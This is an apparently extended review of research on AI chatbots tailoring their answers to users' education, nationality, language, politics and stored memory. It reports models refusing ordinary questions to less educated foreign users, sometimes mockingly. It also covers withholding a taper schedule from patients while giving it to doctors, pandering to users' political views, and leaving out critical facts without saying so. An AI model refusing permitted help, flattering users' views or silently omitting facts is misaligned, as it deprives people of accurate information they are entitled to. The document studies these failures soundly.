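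Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, studied the effects of users' education, English proficiency and country of origin. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all released in early 2024 or before. They put a short user biography before each of 1,000 multiple-choice science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. They ran every condition four times and included a control with no biography.

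In one comparison, the biographies were nearly identical except for education and country. The table shows accuracy on the science questions.

| User | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
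| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude 3 Opus was much less accurate for the less educated Iranian than for anyone else, although neither nationality nor education had a large effect alone. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed with these biographies, but with another set it fell by two to three points for less educated users. Llama 3's accuracy fell for everyone with a biography, and it was lower for the more educated American than for the less educated one. Its results look more like distraction by the extra text than discrimination against a group.

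On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described a user who was not a native English speaker. But GPT-4 had written some of these biographies when asked for somebody "very uneducated" who "speaks poor English", so they may have been caricatures. The questions were always in the same standard English, so the experiment tested only the effect of the description. Real learners' grammar might have a different effect.

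Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when it was given no user biography. The researchers counted only correct answers towards accuracy, so refusals explain part of its lower scores. It sometimes told less educated foreign users that it could not answer questions about nuclear power or the September 11 attacks. The researchers judged 43.74% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking, and some imitated broken English. The figure was below 1% for more educated users and for the other models.

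Evidence is mixed on whether personal information generally makes models less accurate. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), a small model acted as a student and learned facts by questioning a larger model, its teacher. Students whose teacher drew on a user's history were on average 10.5% less accurate afterwards than those with a teacher that did not. But in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), personal information made little difference. When users stated an opinion about a philosophy question, models' accuracy fell by an average of 14 points without personalisation and 15 points with it. Eight of the nine models were not significantly more likely to accept a user's wrong belief when they had personal information about that user.

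### True answers that leave facts out

Multiple-choice tests can't detect omissions, because the model only picks an option. Open-ended medical questions are more useful for this. In a small study from spring 2026, *How Claude 4.5 Haiku Adapts Medical Facts Based on User Personas*, Aiersilan asked the model about four possible findings on a chest X-ray. Eleven personas each asked every question six times, giving 264 answers. Another Claude model judged how many key facts each answer covered and whether it withheld information. The table shows the four types of user that had both a calm and an anxious version.

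| User | Facts covered, calm | Facts covered, anxious | Withheld information, calm | Withheld information, anxious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 86.9% | 80.8% | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| Layperson | 95.4% | 91.7% | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Expert | 92.1% | 95.4% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Parent | 76.3% | 76.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |

The model never refused to answer, but the judge found that it withheld information from parents more than half the time. When a calm parent asked about a lung mass, the model left out the size that defines a mass (3 cm) and said that most such masses in children are not cancer. It told a calm novice that lung cancer was the "most concerning possibility". Both answers could pass a fact-check, yet the parent might be much less worried than the novice.

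Some of these differences may be justified. The parent was asking about a child, and a mass may well mean something different in a child than in an adult. If a parent doesn't need the 3 cm threshold, leaving it out is a simplification. The judge compared the answers with a list of key facts, which can't show which facts a particular parent needs.

The results only partly support Aiersilan's conclusion that the user's emotional state caused more of the variation than expertise did. Anxious novices got less information than calm ones, but the anxious expert got more of the key facts than the calm expert, and the two parents had identical scores. Being a parent mattered more than being anxious. Each persona received only 24 answers, so 12.5% is three answers and 41.7% is ten. No human checked the judge's scores.

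Larger gaps can appear when a model withholds information for safety reasons depending on the user's role. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) presented the same medical problems as questions from patients and as consultations from doctors. In one case, the user had ten days' supply left of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. In all five graded answers, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but it gave one to a psychiatrist. It did warn the patient about stopping suddenly and suggest ways to get more of the drug.

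For eight of these cases, Gringras listed the steps that a good answer should include and marked those likely to conflict with safety training, such as the dosing schedule. Averaged over five models, answers to patients included 68.9% of the marked steps, and answers to doctors included 82.0%. For the other steps, the figures were 71.2% and 72.9%, a difference that chance could explain. If the models had only been simplifying for patients, they would probably have left out more of both kinds of step.

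However, the patient and doctor versions also differed in wording and clinical details, so the user's identity may not explain the whole gap. The size of the gap also depends on which model scores the answers. Gringras had Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash score how harmful each answer's omissions were, from 0 to 4. For Claude Opus 4.6's answers, the gap between patients and doctors was 0.65 points when Claude scored them and 0.06 when Gemini scored them.

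A test of newer models suggests that a user's background alone now has little effect on what models leave out. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave five models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, 100 everyday questions, each with a hidden risk. In one, the model's memory recorded that the user had a petrol generator and an attached garage, and the user asked where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. Cahyono then added one line to the memory, saying that the user spoke English as a second language, had left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia.

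None of these lines about the user raised the share of answers that missed a critical fact by more than eight percentage points, and most had no clear effect. The eight-point increase occurred in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite when the line said the user spoke English as a second language. But three irrelevant lines of memory raised the same model's rate by 12 points, so the eight-point increase could have come from adding text, regardless of what the text said about the user.

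A stored preference for short answers had a much larger effect. When the memory recorded that the user "prefers short, simple answers", the share of answers missing a critical fact rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 7% to 23% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers did not indicate that anything was missing. A memory of the user as anxious and bad with numbers also increased omissions in three of the five models, even compared with irrelevant lines. This agrees with part of Aiersilan's finding, but the memory also described the user as overwhelmed by detailed information, which is close to a request for less of it.

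Most of the facts were lost because the answers were shorter. Answers written with a preference or trait in memory missed a critical fact 14 percentage points more often overall, but only three points more often than other answers of the same length. The models also cut optional facts more than critical ones. One of Gemini's answers about the generator shrank from 333 words to 23. It no longer mentioned carbon monoxide but still told the user to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors. The two AI judges disagreed on whether this conveyed the warning about running the generator indoors, so even with a fixed list of facts, it can be hard to tell a simplification from an omission.

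Cahyono also tried instructing the models to keep essential information and disclose any omissions. When the memory described the user as anxious and fond of short answers, and the user also asked for simplicity, the instruction reduced the share of Gemini's answers with undisclosed omissions from 54% to 5%. The share missing a critical fact fell only from 68% to 58%, so the instruction mainly made Gemini disclose its omissions.

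### Tests that use news facts

Of the tests with real news, the rewriting experiment by Yu and colleagues has the most detailed count of facts. A researcher and a journalist picked 31 facts that readers needed to understand the 12 articles, two to four for each. The models, which included GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, kept 70.8% to 80.3% of them on average. Telling the models explicitly to preserve the facts and the balance between positions raised this by only 2.8 to 8.9 percentage points. Some loss of detail was likely because the rewrites had to be short, about 120 to 180 words in English and German.

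None of the omissions changed an article's main idea, but some mattered. One German article described a plan to convert empty buildings into affordable housing. DeepSeek's version for young readers explained the plan's aims but left out that safety requirements would still apply, while its version for language learners included this fact. The versions did not contradict each other, and a young reader would have had no reason to suspect an omission.

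The average overlap between two audiences' versions, counting only the essential facts, was between 0.71 and 0.79, depending on the model. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the audience, because each model wrote only one version per audience and prompt. The pair of audiences whose versions differed most also varied by model. For Qwen it was young people and small-town residents, and for GPT-6 Luna it was older radio listeners and language learners. If particular facts were reliably missing from the versions for particular audiences, the results would probably have been more similar across models.

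Chance could easily produce differences of this size. GPT-6 Luna kept 77.6% of the essential facts. If it had kept each fact at random with that probability, two versions for the same audience would have had an average overlap of about 0.63, lower than the 0.76 that Yu and colleagues found between versions for different audiences. The actual variation due to chance is probably smaller, since a model will keep some facts nearly every time, but measuring it would require several versions for the same audience.

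In a small test for *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers asked ChatGPT for three news articles from March 2025 on behalf of Democratic and Republican personas, then repeated the requests on another day. The same persona got mostly different stories the second time, and the researchers found no link between the personas and the stories chosen. If they had asked only once, they could easily have mistaken one day's selection for the news ChatGPT gives Democrats or Republicans.

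## Studies in which the model infers the audience from conversation or language

A user who complains that newspapers hide the truth about immigration gives a chatbot a hint about their politics, and one who writes in Kurdish gives it a hint about their background. Researchers have looked for the effects of such hints in long arguments, stored opinions and questions translated between languages. These effects are hard to isolate because a hint usually also changes something else, such as the arguments the model has just read or the sources it finds.

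### Simulated users who never state their politics

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 play five kinds of American: a right-wing populist, a mainstream conservative, a centrist, a mainstream liberal and a progressive activist. Each had a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic version, which made 15 characters. In early 2026 the characters discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Grok. The researchers ran each character 100 times.

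The characters wrote short messages, like social media posts, and never named their ideology. GPT-4o could usually classify a character as liberal or conservative from an opening message alone, though it often confused the two conservative characters with each other and mistook some of the populist's messages for the progressive's.

Both chatbots recommended different news outlets to different characters. The table groups Grok's recommendations by the outlet's AllSides rating and shows which characters received them.

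| User | Left | Lean left | Centre | Lean right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive activist | 60% | 20% | 11% | 2% | 2% |
| Mainstream liberal | 21% | 43% | 25% | 7% | 1% |
| Centrist | 12% | 24% | 25% | 9% | 2% |
| Mainstream conservative | 4% | 8% | 20% | 37% | 43% |
| Right-wing populist | 3% | 5% | 18% | 45% | 52% |

The two conservatives received 95% of Grok's recommendations of right-rated outlets, and the two liberals received 81% of its recommendations of left-rated ones. Each column of the table adds up to about 100% across users, so the table does not show the mix of outlets in any one user's list. If Grok rarely recommended left-rated outlets to anyone, even the progressive's list could have been mostly centrist. ChatGPT tended to recommend liberal and centrist outlets to a wider range of users, while Grok recommended conservative outlets more widely, especially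 Fox News.

The chatbots also tailored recommendations that had nothing to do with the debates. The progressive characters got 39% of ChatGPT's recommendations of health-food and vegan restaurants, compared with the 20% they would have got from an even split among the five identities. ChatGPT spread most other kinds of restaurant almost evenly. This result is hard to explain unless ChatGPT was guessing what kind of person was asking.

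According to the abstract of *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations.

### Identity mixed with persuasion

The agreement rate is weaker evidence of tailoring than it looks, because the characters were instructed to debate the chatbot and persuade it to change its position. A character ended the conversation with one codeword if it had convinced the chatbot and another if it thought it never would. The agreement rate therefore measures how often DeepSeek, playing a character, signalled that it had convinced the chatbot.

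Bisbee and colleagues checked whether the characters had given way instead. GPT-4o rated the characters as holding their positions more than 85% of the time under most conditions. This rules out that explanation, but a character that holds its position can still misread a polite reply as a concession.

The results for tone suggest that the characters' own judgment affected the agreement rate. Averaged over the five identities, 87% of conversations with sympathetic characters ended in agreement, compared with 82% for curious characters and 67% for confrontational ones. A longer abstract of *AI Pandering* describes the pandering as strongest among extreme and confrontational users, but by this measure confrontational characters had the lowest rate for four of the five identities. They had instructions to assume that many opposing arguments were made in bad faith, so they may have been slower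 to believe that the chatbot agreed.

Another problem is that the characters' positions were often compatible, so a chatbot could accept both without contradicting itself. For example, the populist argued that people have a right to question official medical claims, while the mainstream liberal argued that medical professionals and regulators should determine whether vaccines are safe. The liberal also argued that US elections are overwhelmingly secure, which a chatbot should accept from anyone.

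The researchers also compared the embedding of each message with that of the chatbot's reply. The pairs were more similar than messages and replies taken from different conversations by the same character on the same topic. But a reply can resemble a message because both address the same point, even if the reply disagrees. A rebuttal of a point about voter ID will resemble that point more closely than a reply about postal votes does. Similarity also rose by 0.0016 per turn, or about 0.02 over 15 turns, which could happen if the character and the chatbot gradually settled on a narrower subject.

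Even a perfect measure of agreement would not show why a chatbot grows more sympathetic to conservative claims. It may have inferred that the user is conservative, or it may have responded to the conservative arguments it had just read. Conceding a good argument is reasonable whoever makes it. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) raises the related concern that research on political sycophancy usually relies on one speaker who keeps disagreeing, although persuasion also depends on argument style and audience.

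Six follow-up questions provide the measure least affected by these problems. The researchers asked them after the debates but in the same session, and used the same wording for every character. Three asked the chatbot to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 that global warming is man-made, that the 2020 elections were secure and that vaccines don't cause autism. The other three asked for an answer in words. The simulated user neither phrased the questions nor scored the replies.

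In the open-ended answers, only the election question produced a clear difference. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020, ChatGPT said "no" outright to the right-wing populist about 60% to 70% of the time, and to centrists and liberals more than 85% of the time. Grok did so about 65% of the time for the populist and 75% for liberals. The other answers typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before explaining that investigations had found no evidence. So the chatbots usually gave the populist the same fact, but more often with a different emphasis and less apparent certainty.

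ChatGPT almost always rejected the claim that vaccines do more harm than good, whoever was asking, and Grok usually rejected it in more than 90% of its answers. ChatGPT's answers about the main cause of global warming showed no political pattern, and Grok's showed only a slight one.

The climate questions are the least confounded of the six because no character was assigned to argue about climate. But the populist had argued that people treat concerns about non-citizen voting unfairly, which is almost exactly what the election question was about. A careful speaker might acknowledge those concerns when answering someone who had just raised them. The election question produced the strongest result, but it is also the one that persuasion could most easily have affected.

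The numerical answers varied more widely. Grok's confidence differed between characters on all three claims, including global warming, although its average ratings for that claim were all in the 90s. This may be the study's best evidence that a chatbot adapts its factual answers to the politics it infers, but the effect is small. The debates could also have caused it, since a chatbot that has just conceded that official sources mislead people might express less confidence in everything those sources report.

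Bisbee and colleagues consider their estimates an upper limit, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do.

### Real conversations in WildChat

To see whether anything similar happens with real people, the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 English conversations that the Allen Institute for AI gathered through a free website offering access to ChatGPT. Only three users called themselves conservative and 39 called themselves liberal, too few to compare, so the researchers looked at vocabulary instead.

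The researchers compiled 60 pairs of politically loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker". They scored each side of a conversation from −1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms). They excluded conversations where the user asked for a particular political perspective, because the model would then be tailoring its language on request.

Across 7,674 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ChatGPT's score was on average 0.32 points higher for each one-point increase in the user's score. ChatGPT's score would therefore differ by an average of 0.64 points between a user who used only liberal terms and one who used only conservative terms. The relationship was the same after adjusting for topic, the user's country and model version. ChatGPT never answered mostly liberal language with mostly conservative language, and it rarely did the reverse.

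Some of this happens because the chatbot is staying on the subject. One of the pairs is "voter fraud" and "voter suppression", which refer to different things, and a chatbot can hardly answer a question about voter fraud without using the term. The adjustment for topic doesn't solve this, since both terms belong to the topic of elections. "Death tax" and "estate tax" are a better test because they refer to the same tax.

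The researchers also compared different conversations by the same user, and the relationship became stronger (0.42). Only the words differed between these conversations, so ChatGPT was following the language of each one, whatever it had inferred about the user. This fits the finding in *Framing the Narrative* that loaded words alone can change a model's stance. WildChat shows that real users' language affects the language of ChatGPT's replies, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT inferred who its reader was.

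### Opinions stored in settings and memory

Researchers can separate the effect of identity from that of persuasion by giving the model a user's opinions on some subjects and then asking it about others. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, which found no link between a user's politics and the news stories ChatGPT selected, used this approach with seven other questions. The researchers, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, wrote four short statements for each side, on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party or a country. One Republican statement was "I prioritize gun rights over gun control".

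They gave the statements to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) either as custom instructions or through its memory, and used a third persona with no stored opinions for comparison. They asked each question in a new conversation. The questions included what would improve America, what the world's biggest problems were and how climate change affects the world.

When the custom instructions contained the Republican statements, ChatGPT's suggestions for America included completing border barriers, enforcing immigration law and setting term limits for Congress. Its suggestions for the world included border security and church programmes. With the Democratic statements, its suggestions included automatic voter registration and investment in clean energy. None of the statements mentioned immigration or climate, so ChatGPT seems to have inferred a wider set of political views from four statements. This tests inferred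 identity more directly than the debates did, because nobody had argued for those views.

However, the researchers recorded only one answer to most questions under each condition, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They measured the word overlap between each pair of answers. The two Republican versions overlapped least (0.23 on average), even though they represented the same opinions, while Republican and Democratic answers overlapped by 0.24 or 0.25. The similarity scores therefore don't show that the Republican opinions had a consistent effect, and the case for tailoring depends on the content of the answers.

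Answers differed less when the question asked for a description. Every persona's answer about climate change covered its environmental, economic and human effects, and the overlap between those answers ranged from 0.30 to 0.40. For the question about improving the world, the overlap ranged from 0.12 to 0.40. News accounts are closer to descriptions than to political recommendations, so they may vary less between audiences.

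The study contains one small comparison of headlines about the same event. Six of the news items that ChatGPT chose were about the end of the Gaza ceasefire in March 2025. Three headlines named Israel as the side that broke it, as in "Israeli air-strikes end Gaza ceasefire", while the other three used wording that did not say who ended it, such as "Ceasefire Collapses in Gaza". The Democratic persona received two of the headlines that named Israel, the Republican persona received two that did not, and the persona with no opinions received one of each.

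Political tailoring would produce this pattern, but six headlines is a small sample. If chance alone had decided which three of the six named Israel, the same split would occur one time in ten. The comparison would be worth repeating with several hundred headlines.

The memory results are harder to interpret because the researchers could not control what ChatGPT saved. It saved nothing when they repeated the four statements ten times. After they discussed abortion at length in the Democratic persona's account, it saved a long note that included the user's reasons. In the Republican persona's account, it kept presenting counterarguments, and after 20 prompts it had not saved the user's opposition to diversity programmes. It saved that view only when the researchers told it to. The two personas' memories therefore differed in length and detail as well as in politics. Memories that build up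 over months of ordinary use may also differ from these. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested such memories in people's own accounts.

### The same airstrikes in two languages

Language is the only cue about the audience that researchers have repeatedly tested on real events. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. GPT-3.5 is now outdated, but the study's design comes close to the ideal of keeping the event fixed and changing only the reader.

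The researchers randomly selected 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinian targets and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets from a database of armed conflict. Each question gave the attacker, date and place of a strike, such as the Israeli strike on the Nuseirat refugee camp on August 21, 2014. GPT-3.5 answered each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the group under attack. The model also translated the questions and answers, and native speakers checked a sample.

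The model gave death tolls that were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic (±11 percentage points) and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish (±12). These figures exclude evasive answers, in which the model denied that the strike had happened or described a different event. Such answers were about seven times as common in Hebrew as in Arabic, and occurred in Turkish but never in Kurdish. When asked in Turkish about Turkish airstrikes, the model several times described how the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, had killed 13 Turkish captives in a cave. Counting evasive answers as zero deaths would widen the gap between languages to more than 50%.

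The accounts also differed when the researchers asked what had happened in each strike. GPT-3.5 mentioned civilian casualties more than twice as often in Arabic as in Hebrew, and dead children six times as often. It referred to the United Nations 13 times in Arabic and never in Hebrew, and used "terrorist" more than six times as often in Hebrew. The Kurdish answers mentioned children ten times as often as the Turkish answers did, but "terrorist" was only 8% more frequent in Turkish.

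GPT-3.5 may have tailored its figures to each side, but Steinert and Kazenwadel tested another explanation, that its Arabic answers repeated exaggerated death tolls from the Arabic press. They looked up Arabic news reports from the days after the Israeli strikes and found that the death tolls matched the conflict database, which draws largely on international media. The Arabic answers were therefore not repeating an exaggeration in the press. GPT-3.5's figures in both Arabic and Hebrew were higher than those in the news reports, though the lower Hebrew figures were, on average, closer to the record.

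The researchers think GPT-3.5 could not connect a particular strike with its death toll, so it supplied numbers that often appear near similar words in its training text. Those numbers may have come from deadlier and more famous attacks or from totals for a whole war. Text in the language of the people under attack probably contains more reports of such losses than text in the attacker's language, which may contain few. A search of Turkish news found a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes, which may explain why GPT-3.5 so often changed the subject when answering in Turkish.

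The amount of training text in a language does not explain the pattern by itself. The model gave lower death tolls in the attacker's language in both conflicts, even though Hebrew has far fewer speakers than Arabic and Turkish has far more than Kurdish. A small test of GPT-4 on ten strikes from each conflict found the same tendency. Current chatbots can search the web, so they no longer have to rely on numbers imperfectly recalled from training, but search can introduce its own differences.

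### What chatbots find when they search

In the BBC news test by Suzgun and colleagues, the chatbots answered 79% of the multiple-choice questions in Hindi correctly, compared with 89% to 91% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi. The Hindi questions were more often about local news, transport and education, which chatbots answer less accurately. But Hindi scores were still lower when the researchers compared only education questions.

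The chatbots' main problem was finding the right source rather than understanding the language, since they wrote fluent Hindi. Across all six languages, 71.5% of errors occurred because a chatbot found no suitable source or found one with different details. For example, the BBC's Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but English sources put the figure at 10% to 12%. A chatbot that accurately reported the English figure would still answer the question incorrectly.

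English sources do not always lower accuracy, though. Chatbots answering in Russian cited English Wikipedia and the Guardian more than twice as often as the most-cited Russian outlet, yet they were about as accurate as in English. How much English sources lower accuracy in Hindi probably depends on whether they cover the same details as the local report.

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) came closer to a controlled comparison by asking six models the same questions in English and Spanish about voting procedures in ten US states. For their Institute for Strategic Dialogue report, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, analysts compared the answers with a list of everything a voter would need to know, such as deadlines, accepted documents and exceptions. This resembles a measure of fact coverage, although it concerns rules rather than a news event.

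In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Every model did worse in Spanish, with the smallest drop for GPT-5.5 (89% to 82%) and the largest for Meta's Muse Spark (61% to 38%). About 64% of the overall drop came from incomplete or ambiguous answers, and the rest from outdated or false ones. When asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, the models gave a complete answer 42% of the time in Spanish, 35 percentage points less often than in English.

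The researchers ran each question only once in each language, so small differences between models could be chance. The overall figures are more reliable because they average 900 answers per language. Shorter answers accounted for most of the missing facts in Cahyono's tests of stored preferences, but they don't explain the missing facts here, since the Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones.

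Differences in sources explain at most part of the gap. The models cited a similar mix of government, news and other sites in both languages. However, answers that cited no sources, probably because the model had not searched, were complete only a third of the time overall and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish. Literal translation also caused problems when it blurred distinctions, such as the one between a polling place and a county election office.

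Spanish speakers were less likely than English speakers to learn about a deadline, but the gap nearly disappeared when the questions contained false or misleading claims about elections. The models refuted these claims in 91% of their English answers and 89% of their Spanish ones. Journalists have checked many of the best-known claims about election fraud, so the models had many fact-checks to draw on.

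### Political vocabulary within one language

The wording of a question can change which sources a chatbot uses, even when the language stays the same. Factnameh and Gazzetta's *How five AI models source Iran-related information in Persian* describes a pilot study covering six subjects, including protests, the nuclear programme and the hijab. Native speakers wrote six Persian versions of each question: one was neutral, one asked about the future, two used the language of the Iranian state or of the opposition, and two asked whether a claim from either side was true. All five models could search the web.

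ChatGPT and Claude tended to treat the loaded wording as a claim to examine. Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral more often adopted it, so a question with terms like "sedition" or "hybrid war" could produce an account favouring the state. The same models could be highly critical of the state when the question was neutral or used opposition language.

The chatbots also cited different sources. State-aligned outlets made up 2% of ChatGPT's citations but 16% of DeepSeek's and Mistral's. Gemini drew 20% of its citations from Iranian media in exile and none from international media. Factnameh and Gazzetta suggest that DeepSeek's search drew on few sources and that the wording determined which ones it used. A search for a government's preferred term tends to find pages that use it, so the chatbot can end up with that government's account without inferring anything about the user.

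The study was small (240 prompts), and its results are better evidence about loaded wording than about language. The researchers ran 12 of the 48 questions in English as a baseline but reported no separate English results. Two Iranians asking in Persian could receive very different accounts depending on a few words. The leading questions also took one side's claims for granted.

### Language effects without tailoring

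A model's answers might differ between languages because of the training text, the company's rules on sensitive subjects, or the sources a search returns. Factnameh and Gazzetta list all three as possible influences on answers about Iran. None of these requires the model to infer who the reader is. The model could also treat the language as a clue to the reader's nationality or politics and adapt its account, which would be unrequested tailoring in the usual sense.

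The wrong number of sailors and the missing voting deadline look like the result of weaker sources or weaker performance in the language, because chatbots trying to please Hindi or Spanish speakers would be unlikely to make those errors. The airstrike figures are more ambiguous, because both explanations predict lower death tolls in the attacker's language.

The two explanations are also hard to separate in principle. Much of the Hebrew text about airstrikes was written by Israelis for Israelis, and a model trained on it will reproduce choices those writers made for their readers. Its Hebrew output can therefore be tailored to Israelis even if the model isn't adapting to its audience.

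A better experiment would vary the language and the user's identity separately. Researchers could ask about an airstrike in Hebrew and tell the model in some versions that the user is Palestinian, then do the same in Arabic with an Israeli user. If the death toll the model gave changed with the language but not with the user's identity, training text or sources would be the likely cause. If it changed with the user's identity within each language, the model would be tailoring its answer.

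To isolate the effect of search, the researchers could turn it off and supply the same documents in both languages. For the Port Ellery strike, they would give the model the ten-fact record in English and in a checked Spanish translation, and have it answer many times in each language. If the Spanish answers omitted the plan to cut night crews more often than the English ones when the chatbot did its own search, but not when it had the full record, the gap would come from the search results. If the gap remained with the full record, the researchers could rule out search as the cause, but they would still need to vary the stated reader to learn whether the model was tailoring its account or just summarising less well in Spanish.

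## A field test on people's own ChatGPT accounts

A real ChatGPT account may contain years of conversations about work, health, cooking and perhaps politics, whereas an invented user has only the background a researcher writes. To test whether account history affects political answers, Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project asked ChatGPT election questions through 160 people's own accounts just before the November 2026 US midterm elections. One question was about a news event, Donald Trump's rally in Port Huron, Michigan. The Columbia Journalism Review wrote in 2026 that no study had directly tested how personalisation affects the way chatbots present news, and this audit comes close to doing so.

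### How the audit worked

The participants described themselves as US citizens and lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa or Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. Each answered a questionnaire about their party, ideology, feelings towards both parties, Senate vote, use of ChatGPT and demographics. The researchers never gave these answers to ChatGPT, so any information it had about a participant's politics came from earlier use of the account.

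Participants then installed a browser extension that sent the questions through their accounts between October 31 and November 3 and recorded the replies. Political scientists had chosen questions of four kinds:

| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidates' positions | Where Ohio's Senate candidates stand on corporate corruption |
| The current administration | How the tariffs have affected the country |
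| Voting advice | Whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living matters most |
| Local election news | What happened at Trump's Port Huron rally |

The extension sent every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Participants read all the answers before sharing them and could hide any part. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored each answer without information about whether memory was on. Scores ranged from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

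This design is close to a direct test of tailored news, and it uses real accounts. But the rally was only one of the subjects, and the judges scored slant without checking which facts each answer included.

### What changed when memory was on

Memory made a small difference to slant. On average, two answers differed more in slant when one was written with memory on than when both were written with memory off. The extra difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. If memory had no effect, chance would produce a result this large less than one time in a thousand.

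Answers to Democrats also became more favourable to Democrats, and answers to Republicans more favourable to Republicans, by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. If both sets of answers moved equally, memory widened the gap between them by less than 0.2 points. The evidence for this shift is weaker, since the project reports only that chance would produce it less than one time in 20. Both effects look much smaller than those in experiments where researchers told a model the user's politics, although the questions and scales were different.

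When people asked ChatGPT for voting advice, the judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers. The project also found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Answers with memory on were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage from the project's post that Nieman Lab quoted.

The researchers concluded that the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise. For example, two answers about tariffs could cite the same sources in the same tone, but one could open with higher prices and the other with new factory jobs. This conclusion is plausible but rests partly on ruling out other explanations. Recording which facts from a list each answer includes, and in what order, would test it directly.

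### What two answers per setting make possible

The second memory-off answer provides the repeat baseline. Comparing answers within each account also keeps the user's name, location and subscription the same, so they can't explain a difference between memory on and memory off. If the researchers had only compared Democrats with Republicans, those details could have explained the difference.

But a baseline made only of memory-off answers can mislead if memory makes answers more variable. For example, one user's two memory-off answers might both score 0, while the memory-on answers score −1 and +1. Each memory-on score is one point from both memory-off scores, which don't differ from each other, so memory seems to add a one-point difference even though the average score is 0 in both settings.

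The second memory-on answer makes it possible to detect this. In the example, the two memory-on answers differ by two points and the two memory-off answers by none. These baselines average one point, the same as the difference between the settings, so there is no sign that memory shifted the slant either way. Greater variability could therefore account for some of the 0.12 in the audit, but it could not easily account for the movement towards users' own parties, because extra random variation has no consistent direction.

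Two answers per setting can be used to estimate an average across 160 people, but they are too few to show whether memory affected the news any one person received.

### What a small average can hide

An average difference of 0.1 points could come from a change of 0.1 points in every answer, a full point in one answer in ten, or two points in one answer in 20. If a judge gives only whole-number scores, it can't record a change of 0.1 in a single answer, so the scores probably changed unevenly. Most might have stayed the same while a few moved by a point or more. A slight change in every answer could also produce this pattern by pushing borderline answers into the next category.

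Some users probably had nothing in memory related to politics, while others may have discussed it with ChatGPT every week. An average over both groups would understate the effect on the second group. The questionnaire should allow the project to examine at least whether the answers shifted more for people who used ChatGPT heavily. It would also be useful to know whether they shifted more for people who had talked to it about politics.

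The headline figures also combine all four kinds of question, so they don't isolate memory's effect on accounts of the rally. The rally question belonged to the local news group and Port Huron is in Michigan, so perhaps only the Michigan participants asked it. If the five states had equal numbers of participants, that would be 32 people and 128 answers, probably too few to detect a shift as small as 0.1 standard deviations. Memory might affect news less than voting advice, because published reports limit what an answer can include, but the combined figures don't test this.

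A small effect on slant also doesn't rule out a larger effect on fact coverage. In Cahyono's tests, a preference for short answers saved in memory made models omit more critical facts. A user with that preference saved might learn less about the rally without getting a more partisan account.

### Reasons for caution about the figures

The results are preliminary. The researchers published them early because they were timely, but warned that the numbers could change and are preparing a fuller report with more experiments and audits. They tested one product over four days, with volunteers who were willing to install an extension that used their accounts. People who share their most private concerns with ChatGPT may have been less willing to take part, and their saved memories might have affected the answers more.

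Participants had to be able to hide parts of answers to protect their privacy. Personal details are more likely to appear when memory is on, so participants may have removed some of the most obviously tailored passages. That would make the measured effect too small, and it might also help explain why the memory-on answers were shorter.

The use of AI judges is a smaller concern here than in many studies of slant, because the audit compares scores between settings, so any constant error in a judge's scores largely cancels out. Using judges from two companies also makes the results less dependent on how one model rates neutrality. But both judges could still miss differences in emphasis that a person would notice.

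Even with memory off, according to the project, a model can often still access the user's full name, approximate location and data about their use of the product. If ChatGPT tailored answers to any of these, it could do so with memory on or off, and the comparison would not detect it. The audit therefore measured the effect of memory, which may be smaller than the total effect of everything in an account.

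### What ChatGPT stores about its users

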